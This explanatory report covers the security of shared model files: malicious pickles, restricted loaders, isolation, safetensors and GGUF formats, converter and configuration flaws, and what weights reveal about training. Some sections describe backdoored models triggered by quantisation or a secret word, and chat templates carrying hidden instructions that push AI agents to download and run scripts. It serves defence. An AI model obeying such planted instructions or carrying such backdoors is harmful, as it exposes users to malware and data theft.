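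PickleBall and PyTorch's loader each stopped all 84 malicious models. Of these, 82 came from earlier collections of malicious files found on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to fool scanners. All 84 used functions that a model has no reason to call, such as `eval`, and none was designed to defeat a restricted loader. The result is good evidence about the attacks that people have already uploaded, but little evidence about an attacker who knows which functions a loader allows and uses only those.

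Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that PickleBall checks which function a pickle calls, but not the arguments. In the made-up library, the pickle is allowed to call `read_weights_to_tensor` with any file name, so an attacker could choose a private file instead of the weights. The lists of allowed imports and calls for real libraries are also much longer than the models need. For sentence-transformers models, which import only five globals and call two, PickleBall allowed 1,087 imports and 61 calls. An attacker might be able to combine some of those 61 calls to do something harmful. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall or on PyTorch's loader, and left open whether one is possible.

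PickleBall increased loading time by 2.62% on average, with a median increase of 0.42 milliseconds. The comparison used the Python implementation of the unpickler, which is slower than the C version Python normally uses. The slowdown compared with an ordinary load is probably larger, though few users would notice it if they load a model once and run it for hours.

Setting PickleBall up may be a greater obstacle. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing about 10 to 100 lines, before their analysis tool could process them. Someone with a model from another library might have to do the same. It would be more practical for library developers to generate the lists and include them with each release, as Kellas and colleagues suggest.

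### Loading in isolation

If a restricted loader rejects a model that the receiver needs, and nobody can vouch for the model, the remaining option is to load it on a computer where malicious code can do little harm. This is usually a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one and can be deleted afterwards. The receiver installs Python and the necessary libraries, copies in the model file, and disconnects the network before loading the file.

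| Precaution | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| No network | code opening a reverse shell, as goober2 did, or downloading more programs, as Rapid7's samples did |
| No passwords, access tokens or cloud keys | theft of access to other systems |
| No shared folders or drives | changes to other models, training data or backups |
| Deleting the machine afterwards | malware remaining for the next user |

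Qin and colleagues loaded suspicious files in a Docker container, a lighter form of isolation than a virtual machine. A container starts faster but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer it runs on. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel may therefore be able to escape the container.

Such flaws have become cheaper to find. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), OpenAI pointed an automated system at the Linux kernel in October 2026 and got 948 working exploits that turn limited access to a machine into full control, for about $1,300 each. Hackaday includes sandboxed programs among the possible starting points. OpenAI tested the exploits on an ordinary desktop version of Linux, so not all of them would work from inside a locked-down container. Still, a virtual machine with its own kernel is the better choice for a file the user seriously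 suspects, because the attacker would also have to break out of the virtual machine.

Isolation also helps against code that doesn't come from a pickle. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes flaws in Diffusers, a popular library for models that generate images. The library's `trust_remote_code` check should stop Python code in a model's repository from running without the user's permission, but in one case an attacker could avoid it by naming a file `None.py`. PyTorch's allowlist would not stop code in an ordinary Python file, but a machine without network access or credentials would still limit the damage. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026.

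The file may still be malicious even if nothing suspicious happens on the isolated machine. Code in a pickle can check where it is running and do nothing if it finds no network, as Trail of Bits' demonstration checked the computer's time zone. The test does little to protect a user who then loads the file on a normal computer.

The loaded model is also still untrusted, because its weights may contain a backdoor or code in the pickle may have changed them during loading. Keeping the model on the isolated machine permanently does not solve this if people use its answers. In Trail of Bits' attack, for example, the attacker uses a secret word to retrieve users' data through the application's normal questions and answers, which requires no network connection from the machine.

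Anything copied from the isolated machine needs the same caution, because malicious code may have written or altered it. For example, a model saved there with `torch.save` is a new pickle from a computer that an attacker may control. It is safer to copy only the tensors, in a format without instructions, and to check on another machine that their names, shapes and sizes are as expected.

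## Converting weights to a data-only format

Someone who has loaded a pickle on an isolated machine usually needs only the weights from it. They can copy these into a data-only format, which holds tensors and descriptions of them but no instructions to execute. The two most common such formats on Hugging Face are safetensors, now the usual format for large models, and GGUF, the usual choice of people who run language models on their own computers.

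### A safetensors file byte by byte

According to Hugging Face, which created the format, a safetensors file begins with an 8-byte whole number, least significant byte first, that gives the length of the header. The header is JSON text listing the tensors, and the raw numbers follow it. For the thirteen-weight toy network, the header could be:

```
{"l0.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,4],"data_offsets":[0,32]},
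"l0.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[32,40]},
"l1.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2],"data_offsets":[40,48]},
"l1.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[48,52]}}
```

The line breaks are only for readability. Without them the header is 252 bytes long. F32 means 32-bit numbers, and the two offsets are the position of a tensor's first byte and the position just after its last one. The whole file takes up 312 bytes:

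| Position in the file | Content |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | fc 00 00 00 00 00 00 00, which is 252, the length of the header |
| 8–259 | the header |
| 260–291 | l0.weight, 8 numbers |
| 292–299 | l0.bias, 2 numbers |
| 300–307 | l1.weight, 2 numbers |
| 308–311 | l1.bias, 1 number |

The offsets count from the start of the data, so a reader has to add 260 to an offset to get a position in the file. The weight in the second row and third column of `l0.weight` begins 24 bytes into its tensor, so it is at positions 284 to 287. The format allows another program to write the tensors in a different order or add spaces to the end of the header, which would change the positions without changing the model.

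A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, so a program can fetch the header from a hub without downloading the weights. An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* does this for GPT-2. It requests the first eight bytes, then the header, and prints the list of tensors. One tensor has 768 numbers and the offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, which are 3,072 bytes apart, as expected for 768 four-byte numbers.

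The same header can include an entry named `__metadata__`, which holds pairs of names and text. GPT-2's entry has only one pair, "format" and "pt", where "pt" stands for PyTorch. Adding this entry to the toy header would make it 31 bytes longer without changing any offset. A publisher can put any text here, such as a licence or the name of a training dataset, and the loader does not check whether it is true.

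### Why reading it runs no code

JSON has nothing like pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes. A JSON parser can produce only text, numbers, true, false or null, and lists and tables of these. The safetensors loader then builds the tensors with its own functions, using the sizes and positions in the header. If an attacker wrote `os.system` in place of `F32`, the loader would report an unknown number type, and if they used it as a tensor's name, the loader would treat it as ordinary text.

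The loader still has to check the sizes, since wrong sizes can make a program read the wrong part of memory. It checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended and that its shape matches its number of bytes. For `l0.weight`, 2 × 4 numbers of four bytes each take up 32 bytes, which matches the offsets.

Two consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the library for a week in March 2023. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, commissioned the work. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, list ten findings, none of high severity:

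| Severity | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | |
| Medium | 3 | anyone could add data after the last tensor |
| Low | 3 | programs can disagree about a header with a repeated name |
| Informational | 3 | the library accepts infinite values as weights |
| Undetermined | 1 | the script that converts pickles can run code from them |

The most notable finding concerned extra data, which let an attacker build a polyglot, a file that one program opens as a safetensors model and another opens as a different model in a different format. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive containing four such files. According to Düzgün, the attack no longer works because the current loader rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

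If a header lists `l0.weight` twice, Hugging Face's library rejects the file, but some JSON parsers keep the first entry and others keep the last. Two programs could therefore load different weights from the same file, and testing the model in one would not test the weights loaded by the other. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended writing a specification that forbids repeated names and eventually replacing JSON.

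Several of the remaining findings involve sizes or positions that the library did not check properly, which could crash a program or give it wrong numbers. The auditors reported no way to make the loader itself run an attacker's code, and they praised its memory safety. The audit lasted only a week, though, and they warn that their list may be incomplete.

On 8 April 2026 the PyTorch Foundation (2026), part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, announced that it had taken on safetensors, previously Hugging Face's own project, as a hosted project. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the company created the format because pickle's risks became unacceptable once sharing models was central to the field. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while the format and the functions that programs use stay the same, according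 to AI Productivity's *Safetensors Moves to PyTorch Foundation Under Linux Foundation Governance*.

### GGUF

A GGUF file, which llama.cpp and similar programs can run, contains a header, a metadata table, a table of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. The metadata includes more than safetensors files normally contain, such as the chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads.

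People usually quantise a model when they convert it to GGUF, rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* counts over 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in GGUF. Quantised weights differ from the originals, so comparing the two sets of values can show only that they are close.

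An attacker can exploit the rounding. *Mind the Gap* describes a way to train a language model that behaves normally at full precision and badly after quantisation. The attack worked on three popular models and nine GGUF number types. The paper reports an effect of 88.7% for writing insecure code and 85.0% for inserting content the attacker chose, apparently the difference between the quantised and the original model. Quantising the model oneself doesn't protect against the attack, because the attacker prepares the weights before quantisation. A receiver who plans to run the GGUF version should therefore test that version and not rely on tests of the original.

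### Converting a pickle

To convert a pickle, the receiver loads it once on an isolated machine, with the restricted loader if it accepts the file, and saves the tensors. For the toy network's state dict this takes a few lines:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file, load_file

old = torch.load("mymodule.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
save_file(old, "mymodule.safetensors")

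new = load_file("mymodule.safetensors")
assert old.keys() == new.keys()
for name in old:
    assert old[name].dtype == new[name].dtype
    assert torch.equal(old[name], new[name])
```

The last five lines check the copy. `torch.equal` compares the shapes and values, and any mismatch stops the program with an error. The check also fails if a tensor contains NaN, the value for an undefined result, because NaN never equals itself. A finished model should not normally contain NaN, so this failure is worth investigating.

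Each comparison can catch a different mistake:

| What to compare | Example of a mistake it catches |
|---|---|
| Names | the converter left out a tensor |
| Shapes and number types | it rounded 32-bit numbers to 16 bits |
| Values | it swapped two tensors of the same shape |
| Outputs | the original model had a setting that was not in any tensor |

To compare outputs, the receiver loads each set of weights into the network's code and gives both networks the same input. For the input 1, 1, 1, 1, both versions of the toy network should output about 0.16. This test matters more if the original file contained a whole network object, because the object may include settings that the new file lacks. Random steps used only in training, such as dropout, have to be off, or the outputs will differ even when the conversion is correct.

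All these checks compare the new file with the model in memory, which code in the pickle may already have altered. If the receiver had to load the file without restrictions, it is worthwhile to unzip the original archive on a clean machine, without loading its pickle, and compare the raw bytes. In the toy example, `data/0` to `data/3` joined in order should be identical to the last 52 bytes of the safetensors file. This direct comparison only works if both files keep the tensors in the same order and each tensor fills its own storage from start to end. For other layouts, the receiver has to use the offsets and strides from the disassembled pickle.

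After the checks, the receiver should delete the pickle so that no program loads it by mistake. Recording the file's source and hash (a short fingerprint computed from its bytes) before deleting it makes the model easier to trace later.

### What conversion loses

Safetensors files can hold only tensors and text, and `save_file` raises an error if a training checkpoint contains anything other than tensors. The programmer can store the number of passes through the data as text in the metadata and save the optimiser's tensors under names they choose, but the program that loads the file must then use the same names. A model such as Flair's also needs new code to rebuild its Python objects.

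The format also cannot record that two tensors share numbers. Each tensor must start where the previous one ended, so two names cannot refer to the same bytes. In an example from the PyTorch documentation, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second shares four of them. A safetensors file would have to store 13 numbers, nine for the first tensor and four for the second.

Many language models deliberately use one large table both to read words and to predict them. If a converter writes the table twice, the file grows and the two copies become independent, so someone who fine-tunes the model might change one and not the other. For this reason, Hugging Face's `save_file` rejects tensors that share memory. Another function, `save_model`, writes one copy and relies on the network's code to reconnect it in both places after loading.

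Conversion can also remove data nobody meant to share. When PyTorch saves a small slice of a tensor, the file contains the whole tensor's numbers, but a safetensors file contains only the slice, because every byte of its data has to belong to a tensor listed in the header.

### Converters as targets

A converter opens the files that people want to avoid opening, as Dahlgren and colleagues warned in their 2023 audit. Hugging Face's conversion script called `torch.load` without restrictions, and its documentation described the result as safe without mentioning the danger to the machine doing the conversion. The auditors could not rate the severity because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its own servers.

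In February 2024, HiddenLayer showed that this weakness could be used to attack Hugging Face's public conversion service. When a user named a model, the service's bot converted it and sent the new file to the model's owner as a proposed change. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, an attacker could take over the service with a single malicious model and then send proposals under the bot's name.

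The owner of a repository must accept a proposed change before it takes effect, but a proposal from a familiar bot that makes models safer is easy to accept. According to HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, users who had entered an access token to convert a private model also risked having the token stolen, which would have exposed their private models and datasets.

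Conversion code has had later flaws too. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025) describes one in a Transformers library function that converts a speech model's configuration. The flaw lets an attacker run code on the computer of someone who uses the function, and OSV rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

A safetensors file on a hub may have come from a conversion tool, or from a stranger who converted someone else's model. The format guarantees that the file contains no instructions, but the receiver still has to trust whoever made the copy to have kept the weights correct. A safetensors version from the original publisher is the better choice, if there is one.

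### The other files in a repository

A model repository normally contains a configuration file with the network's settings and, for a language model, a chat template. It may also contain Python code. Programs read these files along with the weights, so a harmless weights file can come with a harmful configuration.

Some models need Python code from their own repository because the standard libraries do not include their type of network. Transformers and Diffusers run such code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. In 2026 researchers found ways around this setting in both libraries:

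| | Transformers | Diffusers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | CVE-2026-4372 | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 |
| What the attacker controls | the configuration file | files in the repository |
| Result | the attacker's code runs when the model loads | the attacker's code runs when the model loads |
| Fixed in | 5.3.0, 4 March 2026 | 0.38.0, 1 May 2026 |

In the Transformers case, one field of the configuration could point to a second repository. The library then downloaded Python code from there and ran it without warning during an ordinary load, even with `trust_remote_code=False`. Sources disagree on who was affected. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on computers that also have the `kernels` package. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* lists every version before 5.3.0.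 Pluto Security's narrower range is probably right, because the company found the flaw and names the release that introduced it, about six months before the fix. By either account, version 5.3.0 and later do not have this flaw.

The Diffusers flaws arose because the library checked permission for custom code and loaded that code in separate steps. It read the configuration to see whether the model needed custom code, then fetched the model's files in a second request. If the two steps disagreed, for example because the repository changed in the roughly 0.3 seconds between requests, the code loaded without permission. Hugging Face fixed this by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that the library is installed about 200,000 times a day, though that number includes automatic installations and does not show how many people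 loaded untrusted models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, also told Hugging Face about a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face had acknowledged by late July.

Chat templates have rarely let an attacker run code directly. JFrog knows of one public case in which loading a GGUF file could run an attacker's code, through versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. Most programs run templates in a restricted environment. But a template also determines what text the model receives, so an attacker can use it to add instructions that the user never sees.

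### Two campaigns from November 2026

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün reported in November 2026 relied on such instructions. Two came from an account named Mir2k, which hid a Windows program after the last tensor, where programs that run GGUF models never read. On 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, the account replaced their clean templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would unpack and start the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam.

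The other three models came from an account named timdedid and contained no hidden program. When a user's message included a common phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script, aimed at AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown.

Loading these models does no harm by itself (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). An infection happens only if the user runs the command or lets an agent run commands. The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that activates it. The total had reached 2,807 downloads by the time Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01.

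Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. Düzgün's free tool, GGUF Radar, checks for data after the last tensor and for suspicious templates, and can write a clean copy with the same weights. Safetensors would have prevented only part of the attack. Its loader rejects extra data at the end of a file, but a safetensors repository keeps its template in a separate file, which an attacker can change just as easily.

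The credential-stealing models that JFrog found the same month needed no weights. Their configuration files pointed to Python code in the repository, which ran before the library read any weights if the user had set `trust_remote_code=True`. According to ThreatRoundup, the code collected passwords and keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. The first model also contained the same code in two pickles, which PyTorch's restricted loader blocks by default. Five hours later the account published a second model with no weights file, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. A scanner that looks only for dangerous pickles would miss the code in such a repository. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

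A receiver can avoid most of these attacks by leaving `trust_remote_code` off, keeping the libraries up to date and reading the configuration and the template, which are short text. ThreatRoundup also recommends downloading one specific version of a repository from the hub. Without that precaution, someone who read a Mir2k template on 25 November and downloaded the model again two days later would have received a different template without noticing.

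Taking only the safetensors file from a stranger's repository is safer still. Fine-tuning usually leaves tensor names and shapes unchanged, so the original publisher's configuration and template will often work for a fine-tuned copy of a well-known model. If the shapes don't match, the library reports an error while loading the weights.

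## What the file records about its training

Anyone who opens a weights file safely can list the name, shape and data type of every tensor, and read anything else the trainer saved with them. They can usually work out the network's design from this list, but can learn much less about how the weights got their values.

### The architecture from names and shapes

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is simple enough to work out by hand. Hugging Face's copy has 160 tensors, including these:

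| Tensor | Shape | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| wte.weight | 50,257 × 768 | a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), and 768 numbers for each token, the model's width |
| wpe.weight | 1,024 × 768 | a limit of 1,024 tokens of text at a time |
| h.0.attn.c_attn.weight | 768 × 2,304 | an attention step, which combines information from different tokens, with three lists of 768 numbers per token |
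| h.0.attn.c_proj.weight | 768 × 768 | a return to the model's width |
| h.0.mlp.c_fc.weight | 768 × 3,072 | a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately at four times the width |
| h.0.mlp.c_proj.weight | 3,072 × 768 | another return to the model's width |

The names of the tensors in each layer begin with `h` and a number. The numbers run from 0 to 11 and the shapes repeat, so the model has twelve identical layers. Multiplying out the shapes gives the number of weights:

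| Part | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position table | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, one layer | 768 × 2,304 + 768 × 768 | 2,359,296 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 4,718,592 |
| Biases and rescaling, one layer | 6,912 + 3,072 | 9,984 |
| Twelve layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final rescaling | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
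| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Counting every number in the file would give 137,022,720, about 10% more than the number of learned weights, because each layer also has a tensor named `attn.bias`. This is a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 ones and zeros that keeps the model from using later tokens to predict earlier ones. Training never changes this grid, although its name suggests learned weights.

The shapes do not show every part of the design, such as the number of attention heads. GPT-2 has 12 heads, each working on 64 of the 768 numbers, but every tensor would have the same shape with 6 heads of 128 numbers. Someone who guessed 6 would see no error during loading, but the model would write bad text. The correct number is in the configuration file.

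The same reasoning works for other kinds of network. Inkawhich prints the tensor shapes of a small image classifier with 62,006 weights. The first tensor, `conv1.weight`, is 6 × 3 × 5 × 5, which means six filters of 5 × 5 pixels that read three colour channels. The last layer has ten outputs, so the classifier sorts pictures into ten categories, but the file doesn't include their names. The network also shrinks the picture twice between layers by keeping only the largest number in each 2 × 2 square. This step has no weights, so a reader who has only the state dict must guess that it exists.

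Fine-tuned and untrained copies of GPT-2 normally have tensors with the same names and shapes as the original, so the list of tensors identifies the architecture but not the particular model.

### What a training checkpoint adds

Some layers keep a small record of training in the state dict. PyTorch's documentation shows one for a batch normalisation layer, which rescales its inputs using averages over each batch of examples. The entry `num_batches_tracked` starts at 0 and counts the batches that the layer has processed in training. A count of 250,000 in a downloaded model would suggest that it was trained on about that many batches, though fine-tuning usually adds to the old count and a programmer can reset it.

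A full checkpoint has much more. PyTorch Lightning is a library that runs the training loop for the programmer, and Lightning AI's *Saving and loading checkpoints (basic)* lists what its checkpoints contain. These are the most informative entries:

| Entry | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Epoch and global step | the number of passes through the data and of updates to the weights |
| State of the optimisers | the optimiser's settings, including the learning rate, which scales each update |
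| State of the learning-rate schedulers | how the learning rate changed during training |
| Hyperparameters of the model | the settings that the programmer chose when creating the network |
| Hyperparameters of the data module | settings of the code that supplies the data, such as the batch size or a dataset's folder |
| 16-bit scaling factor | that the program trained with 16-bit numbers |

A reader can combine entries to estimate the size of the training set. If a checkpoint records three complete passes through the data, 30,000 steps and a batch size of 32, then each pass took 10,000 steps and the training set had about 320,000 examples. The true number is larger if the program combined several batches in each step or trained on several machines at once.

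The optimiser's state contains the learning rate at the moment of saving. Many training programs lower this rate towards zero as training goes on, so a finished model's checkpoint may contain a value such as 0.0000001 even if most of the training ran at a higher rate. The scheduler's state can help a reader check whether the rate changed.

An empty entry can show that an optimiser has not yet trained anything. Inkawhich prints the state of an optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9. With momentum, an optimiser keeps a running record of recent updates for each weight, which PyTorch creates at the first update. The record is empty in the printout, so the optimiser had not yet made any updates.

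These records make checkpoints large. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, keeps two extra numbers for each weight: a running average of its recent gradients (how strongly, and in which direction, changing the weight would change the error) and a running average of their squares. For a model with 7 billion weights, at 32 bits or four bytes per number, the sizes are:

| Content | Size |
|---|---|
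| Weights | 28 GB |
| Adam's average gradients | 28 GB |
| Adam's average squared gradients | 28 GB |
| Whole checkpoint | 84 GB |

An optimiser that keeps one extra number per weight would bring the file to 56 GB. This explains Inkawhich's remark that a checkpoint is often two to three times as large as the model alone. A receiver can also guess what is in a file before opening it by dividing its size by the number of weights. About four bytes per weight suggests plain 32-bit weights, and about twelve suggests that the file also contains Adam's numbers.

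Few people who receive a model get the optimiser's state, because it is useful mainly for continuing training. According to Hugging Face, the training program in its Transformers library does not upload this state to its hub by default.

### Saved settings

The training settings are more likely to reach the hub. The Transformers training program writes them to `training_args.bin`, a small pickle that often accompanies fine-tuned models. Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.training_args* describes the object inside as the arguments "which relate to the training loop itself". They include the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data and random seed. `pickletools` can print the settings' names and most of their values without loading the file.

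Some of these settings leave no other obvious trace. Hugging Face's *Trainer features* describes NEFTune, a technique that adds random noise to the numbers representing each token during training. The trainer restores the original layer afterwards, so the finished model has the same tensor names and shapes as one trained without noise. The `neftune_noise_alpha` setting in the saved object is the simplest evidence that the trainer used NEFTune.

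The settings object leaves out the dataset and any custom loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce). In Hugging Face's example, the programmer passes both to the training program separately from the settings. So a receiver may know the exact learning rate without knowing which dataset or custom loss function the programmer used.

Loading an old settings object can also add settings that weren't part of the training. Python restores the values saved in the file and takes any missing ones from the class definition on the receiver's machine. If Hugging Face added an option after the training, the loaded object can show its current default as if the trainer had used it. The disassembled pickle contains only what the trainer's version saved, so it is a better record of the training settings.

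### Class names without their code

Class names cause more trouble when someone has saved a whole network object, because the pickle contains the object's data and the names of its classes but none of their code. Saved whole, the toy network would include its thirteen weights, its layers' sizes and the name `MyModule`. The step that sets negative numbers to zero is in the class's `forward` function, so it would not be in the file. What happens next depends on the receiver's copy of the class:

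| Receiver's copy of `MyModule` | Result |
|---|---|
| Missing or moved | the load fails |
| Same as the author's | the network works as it did for the author |
| Layer `l0` renamed to `first` | the file loads, but the network fails when someone runs it |
| Step for negative numbers removed | the file loads and the network runs, with different answers |

The last case is the most dangerous because it produces no error. For the input 0, 0, 0, 2, the author's network outputs about −0.02, and the receiver's version outputs about −0.57. For 1, 1, 1, 1, the input used in earlier examples, both output 0.16, so a receiver who tested only that input would not notice the problem.

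A state dict also lacks the `forward` function, but PyTorch compares the tensor names when it copies the weights into a network. It reports an error if a tensor is missing or unexpected, unless the programmer sets `strict=False`, which Inkawhich describes as a way to reuse part of a model. With that setting, a layer whose name doesn't match keeps its initial random weights.

The exact version of each library matters, and a pickle does not record it automatically. The `version` entry in a PyTorch archive gives the version of the file format, not of PyTorch. Python's manual suggests that programmers put a version number in objects they expect to keep for a long time, so that newer code can convert them.

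The missing version is often easy to find. Kellas and colleagues easily matched 252 models with the right versions of 16 libraries because the models' documentation identified the library. Some library developers, including PyAnnote's, also keep old class names available for older models. But these were popular models from maintained libraries. A pickle from a student's abandoned project may depend on a class that nobody can find.

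PyTorch's older stacked layout is a partial exception. When a programmer saved a whole network in this layout, PyTorch also tried to include the source code of the network's class and the path of the file it came from, so that it could warn the receiver if the code had changed. A reader may find the missing `forward` function in that source code. The current ZIP layout does not include the source code.

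### Data saved by accident

A source file path stored in a pickle file can include the author's user name and the name of a project, which the author may not have meant to publish. Other parts of the pickle file can also expose information.

In a simple example from PyTorch's documentation, saving a five-number slice of a tensor writes all 999 of the tensor's numbers to the file. At eight bytes each, they take up 7,992 bytes instead of the 40 needed for five. Printing the loaded tensor shows only the five numbers, but calling `storage()` on it also shows the other 994. If the tensor held 999 patients' blood pressures and the programmer shared five as an example, the file would contain all 999 readings.

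Settings can contain personal details too. In the older versions of Transformers whose documentation Hugging Face still hosts, the program by default names its log folder after the date, the time and the computer's host name. A settings object from such a version might therefore include a path like this invented one:

```
/home/priya/thesis/runs/Mar03_14-22-10_priya-laptop
```

Anyone who reads the file learns the author's first name, the purpose of the work, when training started, and on what kind of computer. Kellas and colleagues also mention libraries that let users store output file paths in the model object.

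Lightning AI warns that if a programmer passes a whole network as a setting and tells the library to save all settings, the checkpoint will include that network too. The network may contain weights the programmer never planned to share.

These leftovers are useful clues for the receiver because authors rarely have a reason to fake a log folder's name. But the leftovers are text, so anyone with the file can edit them.

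### What no weights format contains

No common format for weights records the following unless someone adds it, for example as text in the metadata:

| Missing information | Closest thing a reader might find |
|---|---|
| Training data | a dataset's name or folder in the saved settings |
| Order and filtering of the data | a random seed, which is useless without the data and the code |
| Objective | the size of the last layer, which may suggest a task |
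| Training code | names of libraries and classes |
| Random seeds | the seed in the settings, or the random-number generator's state in a checkpoint |
| Discarded runs | nothing |

The most important thing missing from the file is the training code, which usually contains the other choices. According to Kellas and colleagues, publishers don't release the program that trained a model along with the model. Complete checkpoints also depend on that program. Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for training on several devices, can save the weights, the optimiser's state and the random-number generators' states together, but according to Hugging Face's *Checkpointing*, these should all come from the same training script. A PyTorch generator's saved state includes its initial seed and current position, but only the script shows what the program used the random numbers for.

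Discarded runs matter because publishers choose which model to release. Suppose someone trains twenty models that are all correct 80% of the time, tests each on 1,000 examples, and publishes the one with the highest score. If the models' mistakes are independent, that score will average about 82.4% by luck. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the effect is smaller, but the receiver can't estimate it without knowing about the other nineteen. Within a single run, the Transformers program can keep only the checkpoint with the best score and delete the others, as Hugging Face explains.

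The author's account of this choice may also be wrong. Inkawhich warns about a common programming error in which someone keeps the "best" state dict in memory without copying it. PyTorch keeps updating the same numbers, so the file the programmer later saves as the best model has the weights from the end of training, and nothing in the file would reveal the mistake.

### What is left after conversion

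Converting a pickle to safetensors makes the container easy to read, but it can't supply any of the missing information, and it may remove some of what was there:

| In the original checkpoint | After an ordinary conversion of the weights |
|---|---|
| Names, shapes and values of the weights | still there |
| Batch counts and running averages in layers | still there, because they are tensors |
| Optimiser's state | gone, unless the converter saves its tensors separately |
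| Epoch, step and learning rate | gone, unless someone copies them as text |
| Settings in a saved network object, such as how often training ignored random numbers | gone |
| Names of the classes and libraries | gone |

For the 7-billion-weight model, the 84 GB checkpoint would become a 28 GB file. This would not affect anyone who only wants to run the model, but the file would contain less information about how the model was trained.

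The receiver can avoid most of this loss by copying the epoch, the step count, the optimiser's settings and the list of imported classes into a text file before deleting the pickle. If the repository has a `training_args.bin`, the receiver can save its disassembled listing in the same folder. The 56 GB of optimiser data is worth keeping only if someone plans to continue training.

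## What the weight values reveal and what they hide

A receiver who has converted a model to safetensors can print every weight but cannot understand the model just by reading them. Researchers have still found ways to learn something about training from the values. These methods work best for identifying which model another was derived from, and worst for detecting deliberately hidden behaviour.

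The limits in this section apply equally to pickle and safetensors files, because conversion copies the weight values unchanged. But code in a pickle can alter the weights during loading, so a receiver should analyse a data-only copy and then run that same copy.

### One training example changes every weight

The toy network with thirteen weights was never trained, so its first training step is easy to follow. Suppose the first example is the input 1, 1, 1, 1 with the correct answer 1. The network answers 0.16, which is 0.84 too low. For each weight, the training program works out how strongly it affects the answer, then moves it in proportion. If the error is half the squared difference and the learning rate is 0.1, the changes are:

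| Weights | Change |
|---|---|
| first row of l0.weight and the first bias (5 numbers) | +0.05 each |
| second row of l0.weight and the second bias (5 numbers) | +0.03 each |
| l1.weight (2 numbers) | +0.01 and +0.04 |
| l1.bias (1 number) | +0.08 |

The network now outputs 0.50. Training on this example has changed all thirteen weights, and the next example will usually change most of them again. After a million examples, each weight is the sum of a very large number of small changes, and nobody can recover the individual changes from the sum.

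*TopoTuner* (2026) fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of several thousand school maths problems. This changed 15% to 31% of each model's weights (1.2 to 2.3 billion) by more than a millionth. According to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), every training example influences the final model, but later examples weaken the effects of earlier ones.

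A single weight, such as the −0.44 in the first row of `l0.weight`, doesn't stand for a rule either, because it means something only in combination with the other weights. Someone could double that row and its bias, halve the 0.65 in `l1.weight`, and get the same answer for every input. Swapping the two rows, along with their biases and the two numbers in `l1.weight`, also leaves every answer unchanged.

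### Whether one model descends from another

Weights are hard to interpret, but comparing them makes it easy to tell whether one model was fine-tuned from another. A fine-tuned model stays close to its parent, while two networks that start from different random values end up with very different weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives typical distances as fractions of the weights' overall size: about a third for a stretch of pretraining (the first and longest phase of training), about a tenth for fine-tuning on example answers, and a thousandth or less for training on people's preferences between answers.

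*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The test assumes that two models are unrelated and makes many altered copies of one, for instance by reordering its rows as in the toy example. The model's training could equally well have produced any of these copies. Suppose there are 99 copies, and the original is more similar to the second model than any copy is. If the models were unrelated, this would happen only one time in 100. Using this test, the researchers confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. The test needs the weights of both models.

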